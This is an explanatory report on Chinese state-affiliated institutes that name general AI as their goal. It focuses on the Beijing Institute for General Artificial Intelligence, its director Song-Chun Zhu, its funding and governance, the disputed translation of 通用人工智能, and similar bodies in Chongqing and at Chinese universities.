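# Chinese state-affiliated AGI research institutes and their stated goals

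## State research institutes in China and the term for general AI

Several public research bodies in China openly say they are working towards general artificial intelligence (通用人工智能). The clearest example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020, which has the goal in its name. Other laboratories, university departments and centres of the Chinese Academy of Sciences use the same term with varying emphasis. Some foreign observers take the institutes as evidence that the Chinese state is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Others see local research spending and a loosely used phrase. The disagreement is largely about who in the Chinese state backs a given laboratory and what the Chinese phrase means.

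### Who can stand behind a laboratory

The Politburo, a body of 24 senior Communist Party officials, sets China's general direction, and the State Council, the central government's cabinet, issues national plans. Below them, the ministries run their own programmes. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Education matter most for research institutes. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a separate national organisation with more than 100 institutes, according to the trade publication Instrument Business Outlook. Public universities such as Peking and Tsinghua can also house a laboratory or lend it staff. The next level is the provinces and cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, which are cities with the rank of a province.

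One laboratory can have backers at several of these levels. Beijing's city government and both ministries support BIGAI, and Peking and Tsinghua are its partner universities, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. But helping to set up one institute is a much smaller step for a ministry than it would be for the leadership to adopt the institute's goal for the country.

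Backing from a city is even further from a national programme, because a city acts for its own reasons and can commit only its own offices. *Guangdong's New R&D Institutes* (Conlé, 2024) describes how local governments typically take guidelines from the centre and decide for themselves which local industries to advance. Their reasons are largely economic. The city of Beijing's plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to make AI a new trillion-yuan industrial cluster, according to *北京何以打造“人工智能第一城”* (2026), an article on the news portal Sina. An institute that draws well-known researchers and start-ups to the city serves that aim even if it never builds general AI.

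Local governments mostly follow the centre, though Beijing does so less than most. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) used a trained classifier to find changes of direction (broadening, narrowing or reversal) between pairs of Chinese AI policy directives from 1980 to 2024. It found them in 9.7% of national pairs and 7.6% of ministerial pairs, but only 1.6% of provincial pairs, where continuity and implementation were most common. The provincial rate varied widely, from 0.5% in Jilin to 15.5% in Anhui. Beijing's was 8.4%, close to the rate for central ministries.

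Beijing's city government began funding an "AGI Innovation Park" in 2021, according to Irene and Westgarth's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*. The Politburo first promoted general AI in the published summary of a meeting in April 2023. Within weeks, the city had issued two documents on the subject, which Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* treats as guidelines for carrying out the Politburo's line. Because the city acted before the national leadership in 2021 and after it in 2023, a Beijing programme does not by itself prove that the leadership ordered it.

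Official titles need the same care. The start-up GigaAI opened its General World Model Beijing Key Laboratory in October 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's GigaAI Opens General World Model Lab in Beijing* (2026). A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. A provincial-level government has recognized the laboratory, but a private company owns it.

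### The new-type research institution

Beijing's newer AI laboratories, including BIGAI, belong to a category that Chinese officials call new-type research institutions (新型研发机构). The category is a response to long-standing complaints about state science. According to China Daily's *Research staff to be given more autonomy* (2019), the State Council conceded in January 2019 that research institutions still had problems with budget adjustments, equipment purchases, pay incentives and the movement of staff.

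China's new-style research and development institutions began locally in 1995, when the city of Shenzhen, which had little research of its own, joined with Tsinghua University to found an institute for applied research. Other cities copied the model, and by June 2023 the province of Guangdong recognised 277 such institutions, according to Conlé. In September 2019, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology issued national rules in its *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019).

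Under those rules, an institution is an independent legal person and can register in one of three forms. The first is a "private non-enterprise unit", a non-profit that may not pay dividends to its funders. The second is a "public institution" (事业单位), the usual form for Chinese universities and hospitals, which government departments create and lead but whose employees are not civil servants. The third is a company, though the ministry encourages these companies to put profits back into research. The AI laboratories covered here are non-profits.

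These institutions can get money from their founders, sales of technology and services, government purchases and research grants. Local governments may pay for buildings, equipment, housing for recruits and running costs. The institutions may also compete for national funds such as the National Key R&D Program, so a city's laboratory can hold a national grant without being a national project. The ministry encourages local governments to support these institutions out of central funds for local science, so money that appears to come from a city may have originally come from the central budget.

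The main attraction of these institutions is their freedom in hiring. They recruit openly, set pay according to the market and can tie income to performance. In Guangdong, even those registered as public institutions are outside the state staffing quota, the system of approved permanent posts that governs traditional institutes. The drawback, Conlé notes, is that the state does not guarantee their funding.

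A board selects the director. In principle, it includes the funders, experts from the field and representatives of the institution, and it approves plans, budgets and pay. The director runs the research and answers to the board. A city that funds an institute therefore has a say in the appointment, but does not necessarily make it alone. The details depend on each institute's articles of association.

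Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre behind much of the English-language work on these institutes, say in their introduction to the 2019 rules that such bodies "are not state-run". This is a fair description of their daily management, and the institutions choose their own research topics. But they must have Communist Party organisations, and under the rules, whoever establishes an institution can dissolve it. Local governments also have gentler means of influence, such as the "innovation platforms" they set up with institutes in Guangdong. These platforms, which include laboratories and business incubators, bring the institutes public resources and give officials some influence over their priorities. Conlé's evidence comes from Guangdong, where most of the work is applied engineering, and officials may have more or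 less influence over a Beijing laboratory with a long-range scientific goal.

When an institute of this kind declares general AI as its goal, the choice is mainly made by the institute and its founders. The declaration alone doesn't show how far higher authorities are committed to that goal.

### Where the term comes from

Mark Gubrud used the English phrase "artificial general intelligence" as early as 1997 to describe systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints the definition. Few people adopted the phrase until the AI researcher Ben Goertzel put it on the cover of a book.

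Goertzel told the AI Podcast, in *Origin of the term AGI*, that around 2001 he began collecting papers on machines that could think as people do, or more broadly, under the working title "Real AI". The title seemed unfair to narrower AI, which was also real, and cognitive scientists already used "strong AI" for the claim that a computer could be conscious. In an email discussion, either Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, or the entrepreneur Peter Voss proposed AGI, partly because psychologists already used "general intelligence" for the g factor associated with IQ. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who had worked for Goertzel, preferred "general artificial intelligence" because it follows the Chinese word order, but the others worried about how the acronym GAI would sound to Americans.

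The Chinese term 通用人工智能 keeps Wang's word order, with "general" before "artificial intelligence". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two CSET specialists on Chinese science, told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that Wang proposed the term for the same concept that Goertzel had popularised as AGI. Wang also presented the subject in China. Wang (2007), *Artificial General Intelligence: A Gentle Introduction*, outlines a talk at a Shanghai seminar, and Wang (2012), *Artificial General Intelligence*, is the syllabus of a course at Peking University.

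Wang meant something slightly different by the term from what AI companies mean now. In a history of the field that began as the Shanghai outline and now runs to 2026, Wang quotes a definition written with Goertzel, under which an AGI has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". The definition describes an ability to learn and sets no level of performance. Wang distinguishes it from the now common idea of a machine that can solve every problem people can.

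### Two readings of 通用人工智能

The word 通用 can mean "general" or "general-purpose", and it comes before the whole expression "artificial intelligence". Readers can take the phrase as the Chinese name for AGI or as a description of AI with many uses, in contrast to a program that only recognises faces or only plays Go.

Hannas and Chang favor the first reading, human-level AI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. The University of Hong Kong's glossary for interpreters also pairs the two, as *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧*. If Hannas and Chang are right, an institute with the phrase in its name has the same professed goal as OpenAI and DeepMind, whatever route it takes.

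The second reading, AI with many uses, has support from inside the same research centre. In a note to Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview with BIGAI's director, CSET's translators argue for "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers who use the Chinese term usually mean a broadly capable form of AI, not one that resembles human cognition. The analyst Kyle Chan, in the newsletter High Capacity, reads the few official texts that contain the term in much the same way. On this view, a chatbot that can draft a letter, write code and explain a contract may already qualify, and an institute for general AI need not be trying to build anything that would replace people.

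Chinese writers do not all necessarily mean the same thing by the term. In the interview to which the translators attached their note, Zhu describes much more than a versatile product. He says that general AI must align with human logical thinking and meet three requirements: it must handle unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself, and act on values of its own instead of being passively driven by data. What officials mean by the phrase is also disputed. The Politburo's sentence of April 2023 is so short that translators have had to choose how to render it. The South China Morning Post, in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, wrote "AGI", while Heide wrote "general artificial intelligence". Heide also cites a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily* that either side could accept: "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability".

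Some people who use the term AGI may have no definite meaning in mind. The Chinese scholar Liu, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, finds no consistent definition or measure of it in technical writing and much overstatement in promotional writing. Zhu, in remarks that Geopolitechs published in *What is AGI*, complains that most company people who talk about AGI use the word to raise funds and attract attention. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, looked through "Way to AGI", a Chinese community site with more than two million visitors, and found only two articles about AGI as a concept among hundreds of documents. Much of the rest was about making money from AI products.

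"General AI" is the literal rendering of the Chinese and leaves both readings open. "AGI" commits the translator to the human-level one.

### How explicit a body is

With a phrase this loose, it matters where a body uses it. A public institute can hardly take a name without its founders' consent, whereas its director can say almost anything at a conference. Four steps run from the most explicit to the least:

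1. General AI is in the body's name. BIGAI stands here.
2. General AI is in its written mission, such as its charter or its official description of itself, but not in its name.
3. Only its leaders speak of general AI. Zhu gave the 2025 interview under titles from Peking University, where Zhu heads the Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By itself, the interview would place that university institute no higher than this step.
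4. Only outsiders describe the body as pursuing general AI, on the strength of its research or its connections.

The scale ranks institutes by their wording, not their ambition. In 2024 the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software set up an "AGI High-Performance Software Innovation Center", which the Jamestown Foundation lists among the signs of a national push. The center's work includes the mechanisms of large models and new methods for parallel software, in which many processors share a task. Its name ranks it level with BIGAI and above any laboratory that has bolder aims but doesn't publicize them, even though its work would be just as useful to someone with no interest in human-level AI.

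### What the evidence can bear

An institute's own statements are the best source for the goal it wants to be known for, but they are poor evidence of what its staff work on each day. The institute also writes them for funders and recruits, and Zhu's complaint about companies could apply to a public laboratory as well. Papers and software are closer to the daily work, but they seldom show the purpose behind it. A study of how a robot grasps a cup, for example, could be meant to advance general AI or to improve a warehouse robot.

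Surveys of the literature can show whether a few institutes are typical or exceptional, but their counts depend on how the surveyors classified people and papers. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* explains that CSET's earlier studies identified scientists pursuing general AI by the scientists' own public claims. Because the term "general AI" is loose, the resulting counts are imprecise too.

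A government document has the authority of the body that issued it, so a city's plan and a State Council plan are not interchangeable. These documents record intentions, which may or may not be funded. Budgets, computing power and projects are harder to exaggerate than written statements, but a grant to an institute with several lines of work rarely shows which one the funder wanted to support.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in June 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese AGI effort directed from the top. He also acknowledged having no view into China's defence sector, according to the LessWrong forum post *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*.

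## What the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence says it is for

### Zhu's return and the institute's backers

Song-Chun Zhu, BIGAI's founder and director, spent 18 years at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he became a leading figure in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In August 2020 he moved to Beijing. *‘I have to do it’* (2025), a profile by Thao and Ngo that draws on the Guardian and Newsweek, reports that he told a friend China was offering "resources that I could never get in the United States". American funding had become harder to win after an earlier grant from the Chinese company Huawei drew suspicion. Zhu also moved because his daughter, a figure skater, was to compete for China at the 2022 Winter Olympics. Beijing's city government agreed to fund the institute.

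BIGAI names its backers most fully in its Chinese brochure of July 2026. It describes itself as a non-profit new-type research institution guided by Beijing's Party committee and city government and supported by the city's science and technology commission. It also says that the city, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Education jointly support its work.

English-language descriptions of BIGAI name fewer of the organizations behind it. BIGAI's English *About Us* page and China Daily's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mention Peking and Tsinghua universities but no part of the government. World Robot Conference's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, an English profile for a trade fair, includes the city government and the science ministry but not the education ministry. These lists don't contradict each other, but someone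 who knew only BIGAI's English page would take it for a university affiliate.

BIGAI has ties to Peking and Tsinghua universities. Zhu holds chairs at both and heads Peking's School of Intelligence Science. Peking University's *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！* reports that the two universities set up undergraduate classes in general AI under his leadership in 2021. In its brochure, BIGAI describes the Peking class as training an elite "strategic" force for general AI. The education ministry's role is clearest in teaching, where BIGAI credits it with supporting a programme, begun in 2023, in which BIGAI and leading universities jointly supervise doctoral students.

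### The wording of the mission

BIGAI's mission statement in Chinese is to explore a grand unified theory of AI, create general intelligent agents and improve the well-being of all humanity. The version on its English home page is almost the same, ending with "for lifting humanity". Zhu uses "unified theory" to mean a single mathematical framework for fields that researchers usually treat separately, such as vision, language and robotics. A general intelligent agent is a system that perceives its surroundings, chooses its own tasks and carries them out.

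BIGAI has barely changed its description of that agent in four years. In the December 2022 China Daily entry, the goal was an agent that could perceive, think, decide, learn, act and cooperate socially on its own, in keeping with human emotions and ethics. Zhu's message in the 2026 brochure lists the same six abilities in the same order, with the same condition about emotions and ethics.

The brochure is also relevant to the dispute over how to translate 通用人工智能. In explaining its logo, BIGAI writes that the international academic community calls the subject "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". In the logo, the letters A, G and I form part of the Chinese character 通, the first in the institute's short name, and the "i" represents Nüwa, the goddess who created humans in Chinese myth. Zhu, BIGAI's director, went further in an article for the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper,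 where he defined general AI as a system that can match or exceed humans on any cognitive task. The Chinese military's news site reposted the article on October 25, 2026.

The list of purposes the agent is supposed to serve has grown. In his message, Zhu calls general AI the commanding heights of technological competition and promises to help make Beijing a global centre of AI science. Elsewhere in the brochure, BIGAI offers AI agents for elderly care, schools, power grids and emergency services. It also reports applications in more than 20 industries. On the final page, it sets the aim of building an independent Chinese system of thought.

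BIGAI also claims a role in AI safety. It runs a Beijing municipal key laboratory for AI safety and standards, which plans to model human values, align AI systems with them and regulate the behaviour of humanoid robots. The laboratory aims to become an authoritative academic body representing China in international rule-making on AI safety. BIGAI says it was a core member of a 2024 cyber-defence exercise run by the Ministry of Public Security, and used a platform there that attacks large models to expose their weaknesses.

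### The State Key Laboratory

BIGAI's strongest claim to central government recognition is the State Key Laboratory of Cross-Media General Artificial Intelligence (跨媒体通用人工智能全国重点实验室), because a city cannot award the State Key Laboratory title. "Cross-media" means combining different kinds of input, such as images, sound and language. According to the brochure, BIGAI and Peking University built the laboratory together, and the Ministry of Science and Technology approved it as a new laboratory. Zhu is its director.

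The date of the laboratory's creation is less certain. BIGAI gives 2023, but Peking University's English page on the laboratory, *National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is dated December 23, 2022. Approval in late 2022 and an opening in 2023 would explain both dates. The English page doesn't name the body that approved the laboratory. Peking University's School of Intelligence Science also lists the laboratory under its full Chinese title, so both partners confirm that it exists, but only BIGAI says the ministry approved it. That claim is probably true, because BIGAI would take a large risk by publicly inventing a decision by one of its own sponsors.

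If so, a central ministry has officially backed a laboratory with general AI in its name, which is a stronger commitment than a city grant. The laboratory's tasks are also close to BIGAI's. Peking University says they include unified theories, an operating system and a programming language for AGI, and BIGAI is developing an operating system and a programming language too.

Yet the ministry could have approved the laboratory mainly for its cross-media work. The results that the School of Intelligence Science listed under the laboratory's name in mid-2024 are also more varied than that name suggests, and much of the work could have come from any good AI department. Zhu's team reported a system that learned from a small sample and beat people with high IQs on an intelligence test. Other groups reported a way to sharpen images, an advance in neural networks for data arranged as graphs, and a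 test on which several large language models scored below 40% when they had to connect distant parts of a long text.

### What CSET found

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, wrote the main English-language profile of BIGAI. CSET calls the institute state-backed and says it aims "openly" at AGI. The one-page *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* calls BIGAI unique among Chinese AI laboratories in embracing AGI as its "sole mission".

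The staffing figures lend that judgement some support. BIGAI had recruited about 30 top scientists educated at leading American and British research universities, several of them under US government programmes, and had room for 1,000 staff. CSET also found that BIGAI had in practice merged its operations with the AI centres of Peking and Tsinghua. Its payroll therefore understates its size, but its work is also harder to separate from ordinary university research.

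CSET gives three reasons for taking the project seriously: Zhu's work in the fields that AGI would build on, his professional network and his openness to other methods. BIGAI was working on "small data, big task", Zhu's approach of learning many abilities from few examples, and had chosen not to compete in giant language models. CSET's reasons make the goal more credible as a research aim but don't show how much the sponsors care about it, though CSET does say that they regard BIGAI as a key element in global competition.

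The profile relies on public material, much of it from BIGAI and Zhu, so it is only partly independent of them. This matters most for the phrase "sole mission", because an institute whose charter and director constantly mention AGI will look single-minded to anyone who reads its publications. By 2026 BIGAI was also promoting care-home assistants, school courses and a programme to train business leaders. BIGAI presents all of these as applications of general AI, which could be used to defend CSET's reading, but almost any AI product could be presented that way.

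### Appeals to the state

Zhu is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body whose members can submit proposals but cannot make laws. In one proposal, which Thao and Ngo cite from Newsweek, he called advanced AI the "strategic commanding heights" of international technological competition for the next 10 to 20 years. He compared its impact to that of an atomic bomb in information technology.

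CSET reports that Zhu told high-level state bodies that his AGI project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite" (两弹一星), the state programme that gave China nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and its first satellite. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and launched the satellite in 1970, when it was still a poor country. The leadership chose the goals, gave them priority over other needs and assembled scientists from across the country, including several who had trained in the West.

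For Chinese officials, the comparison therefore implies a way of organising research as well as a level of importance. It also flatters Zhu, since returnees from America are among the programme's heroes. BIGAI's brochure similarly calls its organisational model the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), an official phrase for concentrating national resources on a technology. But the brochure goes on to describe a more modest arrangement, in which university professors pursue original ideas with their students, BIGAI combines the results into working systems, and joint laboratories with leading companies bring them to industry.

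These appeals are evidence of what Zhu wanted from the state. He would have had less need to ask for a national crash programme if he already had one.

BIGAI reports that in 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council named Zhu a National Model Worker for his contributions to AI innovation and industrialisation. The citation, as BIGAI gives it, does not mention general AI.

### The speech of January 2025

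On January 11, 2025, Zhu gave a keynote speech at a Peking University forum on "independence of thought" (思想自主), which he argued was a precondition for scientific innovation. A state-run news outlet published a summary and an interview. According to Yuan, Zhu said in the interview that the race to general AI was above all a struggle to control the narrative.

According to him, Americans promote the view that general AI depends on huge amounts of data, computing power and advanced chips, and that other countries cannot overcome these barriers. In his account, people elsewhere believe this and lose confidence, so they invest cautiously and innovate more slowly. International capital then flows to the United States and funds more research there, which widens the real gap. He argued that China can break the cycle only by developing its own theory of AI and no longer changing direction to follow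 foreign fashions.

The argument explains why a belief about technology could have economic effects. But the possibility that investors prefer the American approach because it works deserves more weight. Confidence also can't replace chips that a country doesn't have. Zhu later granted part of this point in an interview with Tencent's technology news service, reported by 晓静 (2026) in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*. He said that chips were important and that China had to build its own hardware and software, but that it should not blame every problem on a shortage of processors.

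Zhu's practical proposals in the January speech were less sweeping. He wanted more public education about AI, research on small data and big tasks, and strong teams that could escape destructive competition. He also suggested large simulations of society in which governments could test policies before applying them. He criticised Chinese companies for all entering the same field in 2023 and imitating the same kind of model, and he did not claim that there was only one route to general AI.

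### The speech of July 2026

On July 19, 2026, Zhu spoke for the first time since 2019 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China's largest AI industry event. The next day, the science outlet 知识分子 ("The Intellectual") published a text of the speech, which it described as 20,000 characters long. The speech begins with the AI boom, moves to independence of thought and ends with how people should live alongside intelligent machines.

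Zhu's account of the United States is sharper than in 2025. In the published text, he describes a "trio" of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington that uses the promise of AGI to attract the world's capital and talent. Even if the bubble bursts, he argues, the data centres, power supplies and engineers will stay in America, much as optical fibre networks survived the internet crash. He also cites a US order of June 2026 that, by his account, made the American company Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models. He says the order showed why countries need AI systems under their own control.

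Zhu thinks companies have turned three ideas into marketing: that large language models are already AGI or soon will be, that more data, parameters and computing power will be enough to produce AGI, and that AI may exterminate humanity. He accepts that safety and regulation matter, but attributes much of the talk of extinction to start-ups that want to look powerful and attract investors. Anthropic is his main example. His view is in some tension with the plans of BIGAI's own safety laboratory, which include work on "superalignment", which means keeping AI systems in line with human intentions even when they become more capable than people.

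Zhu cited the recent fall in technology shares as evidence for the wider argument, saying it confirmed what he had argued in January 2025. Share prices are poor evidence on whether large models can reach AGI, though they can show that investors expected profits too soon. Zhu himself treats commercial value and general intelligence as separate questions in the 晓静 interview.

The most important change in the stated goal concerns society. According to 肖's (2026) summary of the speech, *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”*, Zhu called social intelligence the last barrier to AGI and a distinctively Chinese opportunity. By social intelligence he means the ability to understand roles, institutions and other people's intentions. His team has built a simulator of society from real city districts and anonymised data on about a million residents. It is already in use in a Wuhan development zone, where the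 team's aims include easing traffic and evaluating policies.

The simulator was only one suggestion about governance near the end of the January 2025 interview, but it is half of the programme in the July 2026 brochure. BIGAI divides general AI into two levels, an individual agent and a society of agents, and sets out a scale of simulations from businesses to cities to civilisations of up to ten billion agents.

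In the October article in the *People's Daily*, Zhu wrote that he wanted to express traditional Chinese philosophy in mathematics and to use the simulator to study how Chinese and Western civilisation came to differ. He argued that competition in general AI is in the end a competition between cultures, because rivals can catch up on technology and copy models, while the values a civilisation gives its machines will shape where they lead.

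Zhu had already spoken of using AI models to illuminate Chinese culture on BIGAI's English home page, whose latest posts date from 2023, but there the purpose was "bridging East and West". The October article still calls for dialogue between civilisations, but Zhu now also presents Chinese thought as China's advantage in a contest. The stated goal has thus expanded from building an agent to guiding a society, and from joining an international field to offering a Chinese alternative, while the technical definition of the agent has stayed the same.

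### Interests behind the statements

A director who depends on public money has good reason to make the mission sound ambitious. Officials responsible for national strategy are more likely to support a project they can compare with the atomic bomb than one that promises better robot vision. Zhu has benefited from official support. People close to him told the Guardian that he had received several hundred million dollars in research funding since his return, according to Thao and Ngo.

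Private money is also involved. BIGAI's brochure advertises a group of start-ups alongside its research. One is developing what it calls the world's first chip designed for AGI and is seeking partners to help create the next technology giant with a market value of a trillion. Another, which makes expressive faces for robots, is seeking 30 million yuan at a valuation of about 300 million. Zhu told 晓静 in the same month that AGI was not a marketing term for people to interpret as they liked, although his institute was using it to market chips.

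The incentive casts more doubt on some of Zhu's statements than on others. In 2004 he founded an institute in his home province to build large labelled datasets, and he closed it by 2010 because he had concluded that data and machine learning alone could not produce real intelligence. He held this view for about a decade before Beijing gave him an institute, while much of the field was moving towards big data, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to please Chinese officials. His claims about national survival and civilisational competition are easier to doubt, since they match what those officials want to hear and grew more prominent as BIGAI sought a larger role.

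晓静 observes that Zhu and the companies building large models both have evidence for their views and interests to defend. The article leaves open whether Zhu's approach is far-sighted or an academic bet that has yet to succeed. Industry has a practical reason to hesitate, because BIGAI's main demonstration, a simulated child called Tong Tong, is not yet a self-supporting commercial product.

*Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, a page on BIGAI's website, presents an article of March 28, 2025, titled "AI gets a mind of its own", as a special report by the journal *Science* on the institute's breakthrough. The article relies heavily on Zhu's explanations and compares his approach favourably with large language models. It is unclear whether BIGAI paid for it. *Science* publishes sponsored features, independent journalism and peer-reviewed research, and only peer review would mean that other scientists had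 examined the claim.

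## Other public bodies that name general AI as a goal

Several Chinese public bodies besides BIGAI have general AI in their names. They include an institute in the city of Chongqing, also led by Song-Chun Zhu, and units at some universities and academy institutes. Several directors of the big government-backed AI laboratories in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen also describe general AI as the goal, although the term isn't in the laboratories' names.

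The bodies that most openly name general AI as a goal tend to do applied or fairly ordinary research. The Shanghai Innovation Institute avoided the term when it presented its main results, but it has reported work much closer to what American companies regard as the path to AGI.

The last column of the table gives each body's place on the four-step scale, from 1 (general AI is in its name) to 4 (only outsiders link it to general AI).

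| Body | Founder or backer | Year | Wording | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chongqing Institute for General AI | Chongqing city government | Open by February 2026 | General AI with "cross-domain generalisation, autonomous learning and evolution, and value-driven decision-making" (city plan, July 2026) | 1 |
| General AI institute, University of Science and Technology of China | The university, in Hefei | About February 2026 | 通用人工智能研究所, "general AI research institute" (its name) | 1 |
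| AGI High-Performance Software Innovation Center | Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2024 | "AGI" (its name) | 1 |
| AGI Institute, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | The university's School of Computer Science | — | "human-level generalization capabilities" (undated web page) | 1 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing city government and Ministry of Science and Technology | 2018 | World models as the main pathway to AGI (forecast for 2026) | 3 |
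| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city government | 2020 | "The fusion of generalist and expert" as the pathway to AGI (director, 2024) | 3 |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Shenzhen and Guangdong governments | 2018 | From weak to strong AI (director, February 2025) | 3 |
| Shanghai Innovation Institute | State-backed, in Shanghai | 2024 | "Self-evolving closed loop" (September 2025) | 4 |

### Chongqing's version of Zhu's project

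Zhu chairs the council of the Chongqing Institute for General AI (重庆通用人工智能研究院), according to *在重庆，触摸通用人工智能的未来* (2026), an article in Chongqing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Party committee. Because the Beijing and Chongqing institutes share a leader and a theory, the Chongqing institute is poor evidence that the goal has spread to other scientists. But it does mean another city was willing to sponsor Zhu's work.

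The Chongqing city government (2026) defined the institute's task in *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划*, its AI plan for 2026 to 2030. The institute is to develop general AI that can generalise across fields, learn and evolve on its own, and make decisions driven by values. Such a system would keep learning without engineers having to retrain it and would weigh competing aims for itself. The city set no level of performance, so the goal could mean either human-level AI or versatile software.

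The idea of decisions driven by values comes from Zhu. A video at a conference in Chongqing in October 2026 showed how it is supposed to work. Tong Tong, the simulated child, finds a room too warm and turns on the air conditioner. She then hears her grandmother cough, and a companion warns her that her grandmother has a cold and should avoid cold air. Tong Tong gives her grandmother's health more weight, turns off the air conditioner and starts a fan some distance from her. The scene explains the idea well, but a prepared video can't show how the agent would handle a conflict its designers had not foreseen.

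The city wants the institute to build three technical foundations: a system in which AI agents can keep developing, a large simulator of society, and software that serves as a brain for robots. It names uses for them, including in emergency services, medicine, education, transport, finance, manufacturing and household products, and expects the institute's tools to support one-person companies. None of the plan's 13 citywide targets measures progress towards general AI. They include computing capacity, the number of datasets and AI companies, and the value of the core industry, which is to exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030.

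City leaders set similar priorities when they visited the institute on August 20, 2026. Yuan Jiajun, Chongqing's Party secretary, and the mayor watched demonstrations of car testing, smart vehicle cockpits, robots and tools for governing a very large city, according to Chongqing Daily's report *袁家军陈新武在重庆通用人工智能研究院调研并召开座谈会* (2026). Yuan called for general AI architecture to play a stronger role and wanted breakthroughs in connected electric cars, smart manufacturing, robotics, smart homes and low-altitude aircraft. He also wanted Chongqing to lead western China in AI, rise in the national rankings and develop a recognisable profile. Yuan sits on the Politburo, so the institute has the attention of one national leader, but the goals he set out were for Chongqing, which competes with other cities.

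Yuan gave the opening speech at the October conference, which had general AI in its title. The summary of his speech in *通用人工智能大会在渝开幕* (2026) covers AI, its applications and the city's digital government, but does not use the term "general AI". Shang Yong, a deputy head of the science and education committee of the CPPCC, the advisory body to which Zhu belongs, used the strongest language. He argued that AI worldwide was moving quickly from specialised to general AI, and called for a path to general intelligence with Chinese characteristics. Gao Song, the president of Peking University, offered Chongqing joint research in mathematics, computer science and brain and cognitive science. The scientists and advisers thus showed more interest in general AI as a scientific goal than the host did.

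The institute's main product is a platform called Mingjing (明镜, "bright mirror"), which lets engineers create, train, test and improve AI agents in batches instead of building and adjusting each one by hand. Zhu told the conference that the platform had produced early results in five areas, including drug discovery, vehicle cockpits, and the prevention of landslides and other geological disasters.

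Chongqing Daily describes a trial in Guanyinqiao, a subdistrict with more than 400,000 residents and migrants but only about 280 neighbourhood "grids", the small areas Chinese cities use for administration. A grid worker therefore looks after about 1,400 people. Each worker now has an AI double that receives requests, searches other data for needs that residents have not reported, ranks cases by urgency and predicts where disputes may break out. The newspaper reports that the share of residents' requests covered rose from 35% to 82%, the share of needs found before anyone reported them rose from 18% to 72%, and the number of people one worker could serve closely rose from 50 to more than 500.

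The newspaper does not explain how these changes were measured or compare them with results from a subdistrict that did not use the system. Even if the figures are right, a good database and an ordinary large language model might have produced much of the improvement. The trial tests whether AI can help a city manage its residents, which is a much narrower ability than general intelligence.

Fourteen Chinese companies, including the speech and language-model company iFlytek, have joined a programme to develop uses for Mingjing. The institute gives them access to the core of the platform, and they contribute computing power, models and hardware. Zhu has long argued that large models alone will not lead to AGI, yet his Chongqing institute is relying on partners who bring their own models. This makes commercial sense, but it will be hard to tell how much of any success is due to Zhu's theory.

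### Institutes inside universities and the academy

The other bodies on step 1 are units of older organisations. The University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had just launched an institute for general AI when *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) listed the institute alongside those in Beijing and Chongqing. Chan translates its name as "AGI Research Center", although the Chinese 研究所 normally means "research institute". The launch shows that the university is willing to use the term in public. It does not show how large the institute's budget is or whether its research will differ from what the university's AI scientists were already doing.

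The Institute of Software's AGI centre has a narrower job. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it works on large models and parallel software, and explores uses in scientific computing and related industries. Matthew Johnson, who wrote the foundation's analysis, cited the centre, an AGI programme in Shanghai and new guidance from Xi Jinping as evidence that the Party now regarded breakthroughs in AGI as attainable. The centre adds little support to that conclusion, because its software would be useful with or without AGI.

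Shanghai Jiao Tong University's web page *Institute of Artificial General Intelligence* describes a unit in the School of Computer Science in some of the most ambitious wording. The university writes that the institute is exploring theories and technologies "for advancing toward AGI" and wants machines to move from specialised fields to human-level generalisation, so the term clearly has the stronger meaning here. The planned system would reason for itself, keep learning, and understand language, images, the "language" of molecules and electrical signals from the brain. The university also promises to serve national strategic needs and help China gain the initiative in the next generation of AI.

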